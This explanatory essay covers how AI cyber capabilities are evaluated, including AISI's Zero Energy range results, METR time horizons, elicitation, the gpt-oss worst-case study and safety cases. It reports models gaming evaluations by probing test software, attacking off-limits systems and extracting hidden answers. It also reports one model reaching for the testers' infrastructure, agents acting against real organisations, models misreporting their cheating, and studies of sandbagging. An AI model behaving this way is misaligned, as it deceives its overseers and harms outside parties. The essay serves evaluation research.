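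Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes separate domains for corporate work, management and research. The protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated security software on the machines. The US company SpecterOps helped AISI build the range, which took five months, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, citing another outlet's summary, says the reviewers found no complete route to the goal.

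Each model started on an attacker's machine with a network connection but no login credentials. AISI told it to obtain a particular credential belonging to the research domain's administrator and gave it no hints. The score depended on producing the correct credential, which a model couldn't plausibly guess.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended its twelfth. Twelve successes in 12 runs don't establish a success rate of 100%, but a system with a true rate of 50% would succeed in all 12 runs only about once in 4,000 such tests.

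GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts for both Astra models but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The count matters because a system that succeeds one time in three would fail three attempts in a row about 30% of the time, but 12 in a row less than 1% of the time. Without it, a reader can conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the Astra models, but can't tell how close to zero its success rate is.

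GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429. The figure in Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, came from the fastest of the 12 runs, which lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The article also gives the median, which is a better guide to what another run would take.

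The result surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. AISI also reported behaviour that it hadn't seen on its earlier ranges: the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised a solution. AISI had never used the range before and had no solution of its own that could have leaked into the training data.

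### The limits of the Zero Energy result

Several test conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a similar real company, while others made it harder. The table lists the limitations AISI reported and two other conditions, the lack of internet access and the lack of human help.

| Condition | In the test | Effect on a comparison with real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | Off | Easier than using the public product |
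| Starting access | Connection to internal systems, but no login | Easier than starting outside |
| Defenders | Automated protection, but no people or AI responding | Easier than facing a security team |
| Windows protection for stored credentials | Off, because it worked badly in the simulation | Easier than a network that uses it |
| Software updates | Only those from before September 2026 | Easier than a fully updated network |
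| Goal | One administrator credential | Narrower than stealing data or causing damage |
| Network | Small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Could be easier or harder |
| Internet access | Off | Harder, since an attacker could look things up |
| Human help | None | Harder than with an expert steering |
| Scaffold and budget | Could be better and larger | May understate what the models can do |

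AISI had intended the models to break through the company's outer machines before reaching the protected internal ones, but a misconfigured router let them skip that stage. AISI calls this starting position "assumed compromise", since an attacker would normally have to compromise something to get there. The next version of Zero Energy will isolate the network better and test one starting position inside and one outside.

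Because of this mistake, "no planted route" doesn't mean that every defence worked as intended. The NCSC reviewed a design, but the models attacked the network that AISI actually built, and AISI's own checks had missed the error in it. Real companies misconfigure their networks too, so the test is still of some use as a guide to them. And if GPT-5.6 Sol started with the same access, its failures are some evidence that the error alone didn't make the task easy.

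The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as saying that the findings should be read "as a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for what the models can do on this network from this starting point, because a better scaffold or a larger budget could only raise the best achievable result. But the findings are not a floor on the models' success against real companies, because alert defenders or a working router might reduce the success rate, and the test didn't measure by how much.

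### Which claim survives

After these checks, there is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can obtain an administrator's credential on a small, hardened, simulated company network in most runs, at a median cost of $168. This assumes that its cyber safeguards are off, it has no human help, it starts with a connection to internal systems, and nobody responds to the attack. The same claim holds for GPT-6 Astra at a median cost of $429.

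Zero Energy doesn't establish that either model can break into such a network from outside, because the misconfiguration removed that stage. It also provides no evidence that they can avoid detection, since neither had to hide from a security team. This omission seems important, as one model can evidently be much better than another at attacking a network without being much better at hiding in it. On Zero Energy, one model succeeded in every completed run and the other always failed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared the same two models on short, separate challenges. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, against 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but they were almost level on evasion, at 52% and 51%.

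Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. This may still be consistent with AISI's result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning, and Zero Energy had no human defenders and lacked one standard Windows protection. Anyone who repeats either finding should list the defences that were present.

The results also don't describe the public product, whose users would face cyber safeguards that AISI had removed. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to get round these safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the developer's own figures, and the remaining 8.5% could matter to a persistent attacker. Safeguards may not restrict access to this level of capability for long. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models with comparable cyber abilities during 2027,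 and users can strip the safeguards from those.

Haigh separated what the test demonstrated from the wider claim. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. That judgement draws on both the test and the NCSC's knowledge of how badly many real networks are protected. It is plausible, since the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, but the share is unknown and the test didn't measure it.

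Under OpenAI's safety framework, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" cyber level is to devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI already places both Astra models at that level. Zero Energy is strong evidence that models can work from only a high-level goal, but weaker evidence that they can carry out an attack from start to finish, because the models began partway in.

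### When models cheat

The testers misconfigured Zero Energy, and the models used access that the range gave them. In other tests, models have deliberately gone outside the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly forbidden action to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task should not permit. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

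AISI examined five models on cyber tasks in which they had to find a hidden flag. Nobody prompted them to cheat, yet all five sometimes tried. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs per model:

- GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of runs.
- GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6%.
- GPT-5.5 tried in 11.4%.
- Claude Opus 4.7 tried in 9.1%.
- Claude Mythos Preview tried in 7.8%.

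Constantin writes that the models "cheated" at these rates, but AISI counted attempts, including failed ones. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to try to cheat more or less often, and thinks the details of a model's training matter a good deal.

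AISI used another language model as a monitor to read each model's full sequence of reasoning and actions and label any cheating. AISI checked the monitor against examples that people had identified and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. The monitor could still miss cases, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

Asking the models was much less reliable. They didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

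The most striking attempt came on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert but did no damage. An impossible task can be a useful check if testers include it on purpose in a properly isolated environment, because any reported success must come from cheating or faulty scoring.

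Cheating reflects a model's propensities, but it can distort a measurement of capability in either direction. If testers miss a successful cheat, they credit the model with an ability it didn't use. If they catch the cheat and record a failure, they may underestimate the model, because it might also have been able to complete the task without cheating.

Scoring is also harder because some shortcuts would help a real attacker. A criminal wouldn't have to follow a test's rules about which machines to attack. A model that breaks into an off-limits system has shown some ability to break into systems, even though it hasn't done the assigned task. Finding a published answer to the exact puzzle is different, because a real company's network doesn't come with a published solution. Testers assessing danger should therefore record what each cheat involved and consider whether it would work outside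 the test.

AISI says it manually reviews the records behind all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them. It can't be certain, because its count of cheating cases leaves out any that the reviewers missed. Other institutes have similar problems. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes a tool that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation built to search the records of its past tests for cheating.

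### How to measure a time horizon

Cheating has had an especially large effect on the time horizon, a widely used measure of what agents can do. METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that proposed the measure, put the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes.

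The testers begin by timing people with relevant expertise on a set of software and research tasks. The current set has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that each task's human time is a geometric average of the times of the people who completed it, so the people who failed don't affect it. The testers then run the agent on each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and record whether it succeeds.

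They next fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the same curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use for capabilities.

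Suppose an agent has $h = 120$ minutes and $\beta = 0.6$ (invented values). Its predicted chance of success is about 35% on a task that takes people four hours and about 77% on one that takes them 30 minutes. Its 80% time horizon is only about 24 minutes, so the 50% figure alone would mislead somebody who needs reliable work.

A time horizon refers to human working time, not to how long an agent can keep running. GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy is machine time, so it can't be compared with a time horizon of 15 hours.

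Time horizons also depend heavily on the kind of task. In January, METR (2026) reported that time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A long time horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do equally long tasks of other kinds.

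### One model with three time horizons

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR calculated the 50% time horizon under three scoring rules:

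| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None stated |

An invented example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task that takes people 12 hours. It cheats in four, and of the other four it succeeds in two and fails in two. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 25%, which suggests the task is too long for the agent. Counting them as successes gives 75%, which suggests the agent can usually do it. Discarding them gives 50%, but from only four attempts. When this happens on several of the longest tasks, the choice of rule can greatly change where the fitted curve crosses the 50% line.

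The two higher values also depend on extrapolation. The longest tasks take people about a day, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and METR had no tasks of that length to check the prediction against. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

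None of the three rules measures how well the model would do if it tried to solve every task without cheating. Counting cheats as failures probably understates this, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes assumes it could have solved them all. Discarding them would be fair if the model cheated at random, but it may cheat mostly on tasks it finds hard, in which case the remaining attempts would overstate its ability. Counting cheats as failures is the best rule for showing that a model has a capability, because detected cheating can't raise the score. A low score under that rule isn't enough to show that the model lacks the capability, because the rule may hide a real ability.

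METR considered none of the values from the time-horizon test robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test did little to support it.

The best remedy is to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. Clearer instructions may also help, because METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can change how often a model cheats. Consistent with this, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model on METR's scaffold, but on AISI's cyber tasks it tried to cheat slightly less often than GPT-5.4. A cheating rate therefore describes how a model behaves on a particular set of tasks and prompts.

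### Changes to the test environment

Until the summer of 2026, AISI routinely gave models internet access during cyber tests and turned off the developer's filters for cyber misuse. It said it did this to measure the models' maximum capability, and that both choices were common practice among evaluators. Then, during a routine test, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so they hadn't escaped from the test environment.

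On 1 October AISI reported that it had made security changes to its evaluations and that more work remained. It ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off and the safeguards still disabled. According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI separately monitored the models' actions to keep them within the limits of the test. AISI has also studied unauthorised attacks in simulation, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried them out more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

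Cutting off a model's internet access protects outsiders and stops the model from looking up the answer, but it also removes public documentation, software and other resources that a real attacker could use. A success without these resources is more impressive, but a failure is harder to interpret because the model might have succeeded with an ordinary web search. Testers could make the test more realistic by copying public documents and software into the isolated network, after removing anything that contains the solution.

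## Deciding what a failed test shows about what could be built

A failed test supports the claim that a model lacks an ability only after the testers have ruled out other explanations. For example, the system may have lacked web access, or the testers may have written a poor prompt, chosen a bad scaffold, set too small a budget, left the safeguards on or built a task that nobody could complete.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. A failed test shows that the model didn't exhibit the capability with the prompts tried. Testers can't try every prompt, so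 the model may still possess it. A claim that a capability is latent is even harder to refute, because it also covers abilities that a model would have only after fine-tuning.

### Finding out why the system failed

The table lists the possible causes in a sensible order for checking them.

| Possible cause | Evidence that excludes it |
|---|---|
| Broken task | A known solution, run in the same environment with the same tools, gets full marks from the same scoring program |
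| Safeguards | A version trained not to refuse also fails, and the records show real attempts |
| Scaffold | The tools worked, and another good scaffold gives a similar score |
| Prompt | Several different prompts, some of them revised after reading failed runs, make little difference |
| Budget | The score has stopped rising as the budget grows, and few runs ended because they reached the limit |
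| Model | Success after modest fine-tuning would count against this explanation; continued failure supports it |

The task comes first because a fault there wastes all the later work. Refusals come next because a model that doesn't try provides no evidence about its ability. The scaffold and prompt come before the budget because a bad scaffold can waste extra computation. The score would then level off well below what the model could reach, and testers would wrongly conclude that the budget was large enough.

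Testers can often narrow down the cause of a failure by giving help in stages. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes running each cyber range in three ways: with only the goal and a login key, with a rough plan added, and with part of a working solution. If a model succeeds only with the plan, it can carry out the steps but couldn't find them. If it fails even with part of the solution, the testers should recheck the tools and the task.

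Refusals can completely hide what a model can do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released version of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model from August 2025, scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI retrained it, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

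It is often harder to tell a scaffold problem from a model problem. Wallace and colleagues read the records of failed hacking attempts and found that the model misunderstood time limits, made mistakes in using its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. A tester could blame the model for running a command until the session timed out, or blame the scaffold for not stating the limit clearly. The tester can find out which by changing the scaffold and running the task again.

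Too small a budget has a more predictable effect, because it cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded only failures, however capable the model was.

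### How much each method adds

Better scaffolds have produced some of the largest known gains. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* recounts that GPT-4 Turbo could at first exploit only 5% of the flaws in a test of one common type of software weakness. With a new scaffold, Project Naptime, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it had several. That model is now old, and scaffolds may add less to newer models that have had more training in using tools. Wallace and colleagues got only a minor improvement from a scaffold in which gpt-oss proposed several next steps and chose the best. Building a scaffold mostly takes engineers' time, and however long they work, they cannot rule out that someone will later invent a better one.

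Giving the model more computation per attempt requires less ingenuity. When AISI increased the budget for its short cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the newest models' 80% time horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, about 8% of the tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, so many attackers could afford one. Testers pay much more in total because they need to run many tasks several times each.

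In the study with Irregular, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If $S_0$ is the success rate at a budget $B_0$, the rate at a larger budget $B$ is roughly

$$S(B) = S_0 + c\,\log_2(B/B_0),$$

where $c$ is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings at 5.4 points each, so another doubling might take it to 35%. The line has to level off eventually, since no success rate can exceed 100%, but a tester who stops while it is still rising has found a lower bound. On AISI's cyber ranges, AISI saw gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

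Extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model reached its best score within its usual budget. Wallace and colleagues also found no improvement in biology when they asked many copies of gpt-oss the same multiple-choice questions and took the most popular answer. A tester can therefore be more confident of having used enough computation on a set of biology questions than on a long hacking task.

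An attacker can also simply try again. If separate attempts tend to fail for the same reason, the usual formula for independent attempts is too optimistic. Wallace and colleagues use a modified version, in which the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P(k) = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $p$ is the success rate of one attempt, and $\alpha$ is 1 if the attempts are independent and smaller if they tend to fail together. For example, if $p = 0.05$ and $k = 100$, the chance of success is over 99% when $\alpha = 1$ but only 40% when $\alpha = 0.5$. They fitted the curve to their own results and estimated that the retrained gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published source code for flaws on a private machine, but probably not for someone trying to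 stay hidden on a live network.

Learning from failures can be more efficient than repeating the same attempt. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) started with an agent that succeeded in 58% of attempts on a set of hacking puzzles, and compared ways an attacker could improve it with a small computing budget. The best gains exceeded 40% for less than $36. Repeatedly refining the prompt worked better than running the agent more times.

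A helpful-only version is a model trained further to comply with every request. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% this way without making it less capable. The gain in test scores depends on how often the original model refused, so it was large on the biological threat questions and zero on the hacking tests, where gpt-oss never refused. Outside testers can't make a helpful-only version of a closed model unless the developer lets them retrain it. Testing a helpful-only version can still miss an ability that would appear only with specialised training.

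### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues did that specialised training too, and their work is the fullest public test of a latent claim. They wanted to know how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss after its release. A test of the released version couldn't show this, because OpenAI could neither stop people retraining the model nor take it back.

The study assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. The researchers, who worked for OpenAI, used its most effective internal methods. They made a helpful-only version of the larger gpt-oss model, then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They left out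 AI research because they thought the model was too far from a dangerous level there for fine-tuning to matter.

The study compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below the "High" level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological threats than they could get without it. The study also included three open-weight models from other developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

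The table combines results from the study and the model card. The study used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the model card used the released one, so their scores may differ slightly.

| Test | Human comparison | Retrained gpt-oss | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | Experts: about 20% | Above the experts | Lower |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80th-percentile expert: 63%; experts' most common answers: 80% | Between the two | One point higher |
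| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Median expert: 42% | Below the median expert | Lower |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 80th-percentile expert: 36.4% | Below that expert | Lower |
| Four biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio | Not available for all four | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing | Similar on average |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | None measured | Little or no better than before retraining | 3 points lower |
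| Five cyber ranges, without hints | A professional could probably solve all five | 0% | The same |

The retrained model therefore stayed below o3 overall, though not on every test. Retraining helped much more in biology than in hacking. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of the web. In hacking there were no refusals to remove, and browsing provided useful information only 4% of the time. Other methods each raised the hacking score by at most four percentage points.

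OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either domain, even after this retraining. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release it. The decision also depended on whether gpt-oss would add much to what attackers could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. The researchers hadn't retrained the other models, so the comparison probably understates what attackers could already do with them.

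Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in judging each release by how much it adds. Each open-weight model in a series could be only slightly more capable than the last, so that no single release looks important, but together they could take attackers to a dangerous level. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit.

OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method, using an early draft, some unpublished details and a one-hour question session. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked highly urgent. It declined to run every test with a scaffold that selects the best of several attempts. It had tried this on some tests and expected little further gain on the rest. OpenAI may be right, but skipping those runs leaves a gap in a study meant to find the worst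 case.

### Whether a different actor, method or model would change the answer

A government could spend more than the study's imagined attacker and collect better data. Wallace and colleagues describe their data as fairly small and incomplete, and accept that further training on biological knowledge might have improved the model further. But OpenAI had removed or reduced some of the biological material in gpt-oss's original training data, and the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. This suggests that gains from more biological training wouldn't come easily. In hacking, the main problems were poor use of time and tools, so the attacker would need to make gpt-oss a better agent in general. That is much closer to developing a new model, and a group that can do it may not need gpt-oss.

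Later methods are a bigger uncertainty, because the released model will still be available when they arrive. The study used simple scaffolds, and Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which more elaborate scaffolds that divide a task among several agents did better. Large budgets might also help, though AISI found that older models gain less from them than newer ones. The finding that gpt-oss stays below o3 is therefore strong evidence about what an attacker could have done with the model in August 2025, but weaker evidence about what one could do with it several years later.

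A later model can change the answer. When OpenAI published the study, no model it had tested could complete any of its five cyber ranges unaided. On The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps. These are closed models, but open-weight models tend to follow them after some delay. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that even small open-weight models may reach "High" if progress continues at a similar pace.

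### Testing the elicitation methods

When fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability, the tester still doesn't know whether the ability is absent or the method is weak. Greenblatt and colleagues tested the method on models they knew had the ability. They trained each model to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability by fine-tuning, without using the password, and compared the model's resulting score with its score when given the password.

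On tasks that required a long answer, such as writing a program, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On a set of multiple-choice questions, it took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations that were often wrong gave worse results, however many the researchers used. When they had no good demonstrations but could recognise a good answer, rewarding the model for good answers often worked. Recovering one hidden ability also tended to recover others, even those locked with different passwords.

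Models may also underperform on purpose when they detect a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and a second team of investigators tried to identify which were hiding abilities. Two had been trained to do worse on some tests unless given a password, and the other three had odd habits meant to mislead the investigators. After 160 hours of work with prompts, test records and measurements of the models' internal activity, the investigators classified only one of the five correctly.

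The investigators could then train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of both models that were hiding an ability. It sometimes improved the honest models too, which made the two kinds hard to tell apart, and the investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly. This difficulty matters less for estimating what a model can do, because the higher score is the better estimate whether or not the model was hiding anything.

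Training on one task did not restore hidden performance on another, which seems to conflict with what Greenblatt and colleagues found. This is probably because the models in the later study hid their abilities on only some tasks. They already performed at full ability on the others, so training on demonstrations of those tasks had nothing to correct. Testers are safer assuming that fine-tuning has to use examples of the task being tested. Wallace and colleagues trained the hacking version of gpt-oss on short puzzles, so its failure on the cyber ranges is weaker evidence of what could be built than its score on the puzzles.

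The recoveries also succeeded under favourable conditions. Taylor and colleagues warn that an ability locked with a password may be easier to recover than one that a model hides for other reasons, and their tests had clear right answers. Fine-tuning is least reliable for abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody can write demonstrations of a task that no human can do.

### From failed tests to a safety argument

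Developers want to use failed tests to show that a system is safe. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out what they would have to establish. An inability argument claims that a system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer published its weights and removed every restriction. It has six premises:

1. A red team, a group that plays the part of the attacker, has identified the ways in which users or the AI system itself could cause the catastrophe.
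2. The red team has designed proxy tasks that any system able to carry out those strategies could also do.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has to do the tasks.
5. The system will still be unable to do them after it has learned from use or people have modified it.
6. The red team is nearly as good as real attackers, and the system itself, at finding dangerous strategies.

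A developer can check the third premise directly but has to rely on research like the password experiments for the fourth. Fine-tuning may fail because there were too few examples, the training went wrong, or the system would do the task differently from the people who demonstrated it. Clymer and colleagues also consider failure after training on human demonstrations to be stronger evidence than failure after training by reward, since a system can't be rewarded for a good strategy it never tries. Wallace and colleagues trained mostly by reward. They also tried training on successful examples, but only for hacking, and it didn't help.

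The fifth premise is especially hard to support for an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model can watch for better scaffolds and withdraw the model if one makes it dangerous. Public weights can't be withdrawn, so the developer of an open-weight model has to argue before release that no later improvement will be large enough to make the model dangerous.

Clymer and colleagues propose using a margin of safety, which is the distance between what the system can do and what would be dangerous. Testers can estimate it by giving the system easier versions of the dangerous task, or separate parts of it. If the system can't complete even a much easier version, a moderately better scaffold probably won't make it dangerous. For example, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was so weak that no plausible scaffold could have made it catastrophic.

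*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that tests cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because nobody can be sure that elicitation has brought out everything. Measuring the parts of a task may not help either, because a system that is slightly too weak at each part might learn what it lacks from information it encounters while working. This objection is strong for a system close to the dangerous level but much weaker for GPT-2, which would have needed a far larger improvement than elicitation has ever produced. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much future elicitation could add. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, listed this as an unsolved problem in a call for research that was open until April 2025. It also asked whether fine-tuning can reliably correct for poor elicitation.

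The gap between a model's capabilities and the "High" threshold shrinks as models improve, and for gpt-oss it was already small in biology. The retrained model performed close to o3, which OpenAI placed below "High", but the company was already treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology. Modestly better elicitation might have changed the conclusion.

Newer models also need a larger margin, because they gain more from better elicitation. Suppose a cyber time horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous and horizons double every four months (both figures are invented). If a model's present horizon is $H$ hours, the time left in months is

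$$t = 4\log_2(40/H).$$

With AISI's smaller budget of 2.5 million tokens, the newest models have a horizon of about 2 hours, which seems to leave 17 months. With 50 million tokens, the horizon is 14 hours, which leaves six months. The real period might be even shorter, because AISI found that the horizons of models released over the past year grew about 60% more steeply when it measured them with the larger budget.

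In 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that AI systems still seemed incapable of causing a catastrophe in any environment they might plausibly be in. By July 2026, several developers could no longer rule out a "high" level of biological misuse risk. Clymer and colleagues had expected inability arguments to stop working as systems became more useful, since a system able to automate half of all intellectual work would probably also have some dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have to argue that monitoring and other controls prevent the harm. Those controls can only do so while the developer keeps the model's weights secure.

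## How many trials are enough, and how sure one must be

If a model fails all 12 runs of a hacking test, its success rate probably isn't above 50%. But a model with a 10% success rate would fail 12 runs in a row about 28% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out a rate that low. How many runs a tester needs depends on how low a success rate would still be dangerous and how bad a wrong answer would be.

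### Bounds from a few runs

Suppose a model succeeds in each run with probability $p$, and the runs don't influence each other. It fails one run with probability $1-p$, so it fails all $n$ runs with probability $(1-p)^n$. The tester looks for the value of $p$ at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a model fails all 12 runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 22%. If its true rate were higher than that, it would fail all 12 less than 5% of the time. The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this model's rate is below 22%, which also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

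After $n$ runs without a success, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 medical paper. A tester needs 29 runs without a success to get the bound below 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%.

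The same reasoning gives a lower bound after a perfect score. A model with success rate $p$ succeeds in all $n$ runs with probability $p^n$, so the lower bound is $0.05^{1/n}$. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs on Zero Energy, which gives a lower bound of 78%. Bounds for mixed results work the same way, but calculating them takes a computer or a table. Claude Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 runs on The Last Ones give a lower bound of 9% and an upper bound of 61%.

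Many published results use a different method, which takes the observed success rate $\hat p$ and adds or subtracts about $2\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this method for large samples, but the method goes badly wrong in small tests. If all 12 trials fail, $\hat p$ is zero and the error bar has no width, as if the tester knew the rate exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept such error bars for tests with thousands of examples but argue that they are inadequate for small, specialised ones. Most dangerous-capability tests are small and specialised, so testers should report exact bounds.

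### What counts as a trial

Twelve runs on one network count as 12 trials for a claim about that network, but as one trial for a claim about company networks in general. Suppose a model always succeeds against half of all company networks and never against the other half. Twelve runs on a network from the first half would give 12 successes and a lower bound of 78% on its success rate, although its success rate across all company networks is 50%. Counting the network as the trial gives one success in one trial and a lower bound of 5%. Even that bound assumes the tester picked the network at random from those the claim covers, whereas AISI designed Zero Energy itself.

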